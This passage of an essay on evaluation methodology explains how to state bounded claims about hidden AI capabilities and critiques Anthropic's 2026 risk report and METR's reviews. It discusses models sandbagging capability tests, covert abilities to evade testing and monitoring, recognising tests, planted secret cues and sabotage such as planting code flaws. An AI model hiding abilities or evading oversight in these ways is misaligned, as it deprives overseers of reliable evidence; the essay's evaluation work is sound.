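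Mowshowitz raised a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting flaws in code to help later models. Anthropic explains how it would deal with each one, but Mowshowitz thinks success on eight known dangers would count for much only if they were a "held out test set", meaning that nobody had considered them when designing the safeguards. Evaluators can apply this to audits by having someone else choose the planted traits after the audit method is final. The test still relies on planted traits, but the investigators can't fit their method to them.

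### Writing the claim

Evaluators who make a claim about what a model might be holding back should first name the adversaries it covers. "The model" is rarely precise enough, because an adversary may be the model itself, a user who wants to misuse it, or someone who tampered with its training. A limit on accidental sabotage may not cover a cue that an employee planted.

The claim should then state what these adversaries are assumed not to know. It might assume that a user doesn't know a secret cue or the solution to the problem, or that the model doesn't know which requests are tests. The evaluator can check the assumption about the model with a distinguisher, as for a fresh test.

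Readers also need to know the order in which the model, the method for bringing out its abilities and the test questions were fixed. The evidence is strongest when the questions were drawn last. If developers know during training which behaviour the evaluator will measure, they may improve the measured results more than the behaviour itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

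The claim must describe the distribution of inputs, since the 0.1% limit has no meaning without one. The description has to be specific enough that someone could draw another sample from the same distribution. "Coding requests drawn at random from customers' October traffic" meets this requirement, but "a wide range of challenging scenarios" is too vague.

Any statement that a model lacks an ability should describe the people, time, tools and access used in trying to bring it out, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a failure to find it. METR (2026) did much of this in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Its evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests, with access to the model's written reasoning. It disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement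 and that Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the text.

A claim about what a model might be holding back should give a number and its confidence level, because "very unlikely" could mean one in 20 to one reader and one in a million to another. Where the evidence can't support a number, the claim should make clear that the probability is someone's judgement.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date, because methods for drawing out abilities improve even if the model stays the same. It also needs conditions that would end it sooner. Anthropic (2025) included such conditions in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, stating when its conclusions would extend to later models. Under those conditions, the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

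Cotra might think this list premature. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and that the most urgent need is much more concrete evidence, with less emphasis on checking claims. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible to let readers reach their own conclusions. A precise claim with little evidence behind it would indeed be worse than good evidence with no headline claim. But most readers of a risk report will act on its conclusion, and someone still has to write that conclusion in a form the evidence supports.

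### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15, 2026. The argument focused on Mythos 5 and Model 2. METR's review came out on October 20.

The argument starts from the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to get round the methods that Anthropic uses to test and monitor its models. If models lack such capabilities, Anthropic would probably have seen signs of any serious misalignment, so the absence of such signs is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the rest of the argument fails if models do have them.

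But this claim is itself an upper bound on an ability. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence for it is that models do badly on tests that require them to reason without showing it or to disguise their actions. A model that was good at concealment could do badly on these tests deliberately. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

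Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice the signs, because it had found the first three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the section's conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence would have.

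In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. That is fair, but how long this agreement lasts depends on the reason for it. If the risk was low because safeguards worked, the conclusion might carry over to a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards, but if the models weren't capable enough to pose much risk, each more capable model needs a new argument.

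Of the items on the list, Anthropic's claim is strongest on scope. The report names its models and gives a coverage date. It separates engineered misalignment from misalignment that arises by itself, and use inside the company from use outside it. The claim is weaker on what the models are assumed not to know, because Anthropic concedes that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. It is also weak on order. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic knew what it would measure and might therefore have managed the measurements, and Claude raised the same concern in a review printed in the report.

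The main conclusions are expressed in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". This may be the most that the evidence allows, but two readers could accept the same sentence with estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The coverage date shows when the evidence ends, but not how long the conclusion should last. That date had passed more than three months before METR's review appeared.

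Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered their conclusions. Their agreement therefore adds an independent reading of Anthropic's evidence, but no new tests of the models.

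METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had rated that risk very low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

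On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reader who had seen only that both organisations rated the risk "low" would have missed this disagreement about what the models could do.

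### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose an evaluator has written that "extensive testing shows that Model X cannot break into a protected company network". The sentence covers every user, every prompt and every network, with no end date. One counterexample is a user whose prompt contains the administrator's password. A more defensible version, with invented details, would be:

> The developer froze Model X on September 1, 2026, and published a hash of its files. Two security engineers then spent 30 working days trying to improve its results on practice networks, using prompts, tools and training on worked solutions. They chose the strongest version and froze it on October 19. The next day, the evaluator drew 300 new simulated networks at random from the same source as the practice ones. The chosen version had 24 hours on each and broke into none. With 95% confidence, its success rate on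 networks from this source is below 1%. In the evaluator's judgement, similar limits apply to other users who have no more skill, time or computing power than the two engineers. This assumes that they know no secret cue for unlocking the model's abilities and no password or unpublished weakness of the network they attack. It also assumes that the model did not keep holding back all through the engineers' training. The same training had restored this ability in all eight models in which a separate team had hidden it. The claim lapses on January 20, 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or someone publishes a better way to draw out its abilities.

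The 1% figure comes from applying the rule of three to 300 trials. It applies to the version the engineers chose, because they fixed that version before anyone drew the networks. Extending it to other users is a judgement, since someone equally skilled might think of a better approach. The eight planted models support that judgement only modestly. A method that works on 69% of such models would succeed on all eight about one time in twenty, and a model that had learned to hold back in some other way might respond differently.

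Unlike the original sentence, this claim can be tested. Another evaluator could draw 300 more networks from the same source and run the same version of the model on them. If the model's success rate is below 1%, the chance of ten or more successes is at most about 0.1%, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim.

The new claim does not cover anyone who knows a secret cue. A customer who suspects that the developer planted one would gain almost nothing from another 300 or even 300,000 networks. They would need evidence about how the model was trained and who had access to it during training.
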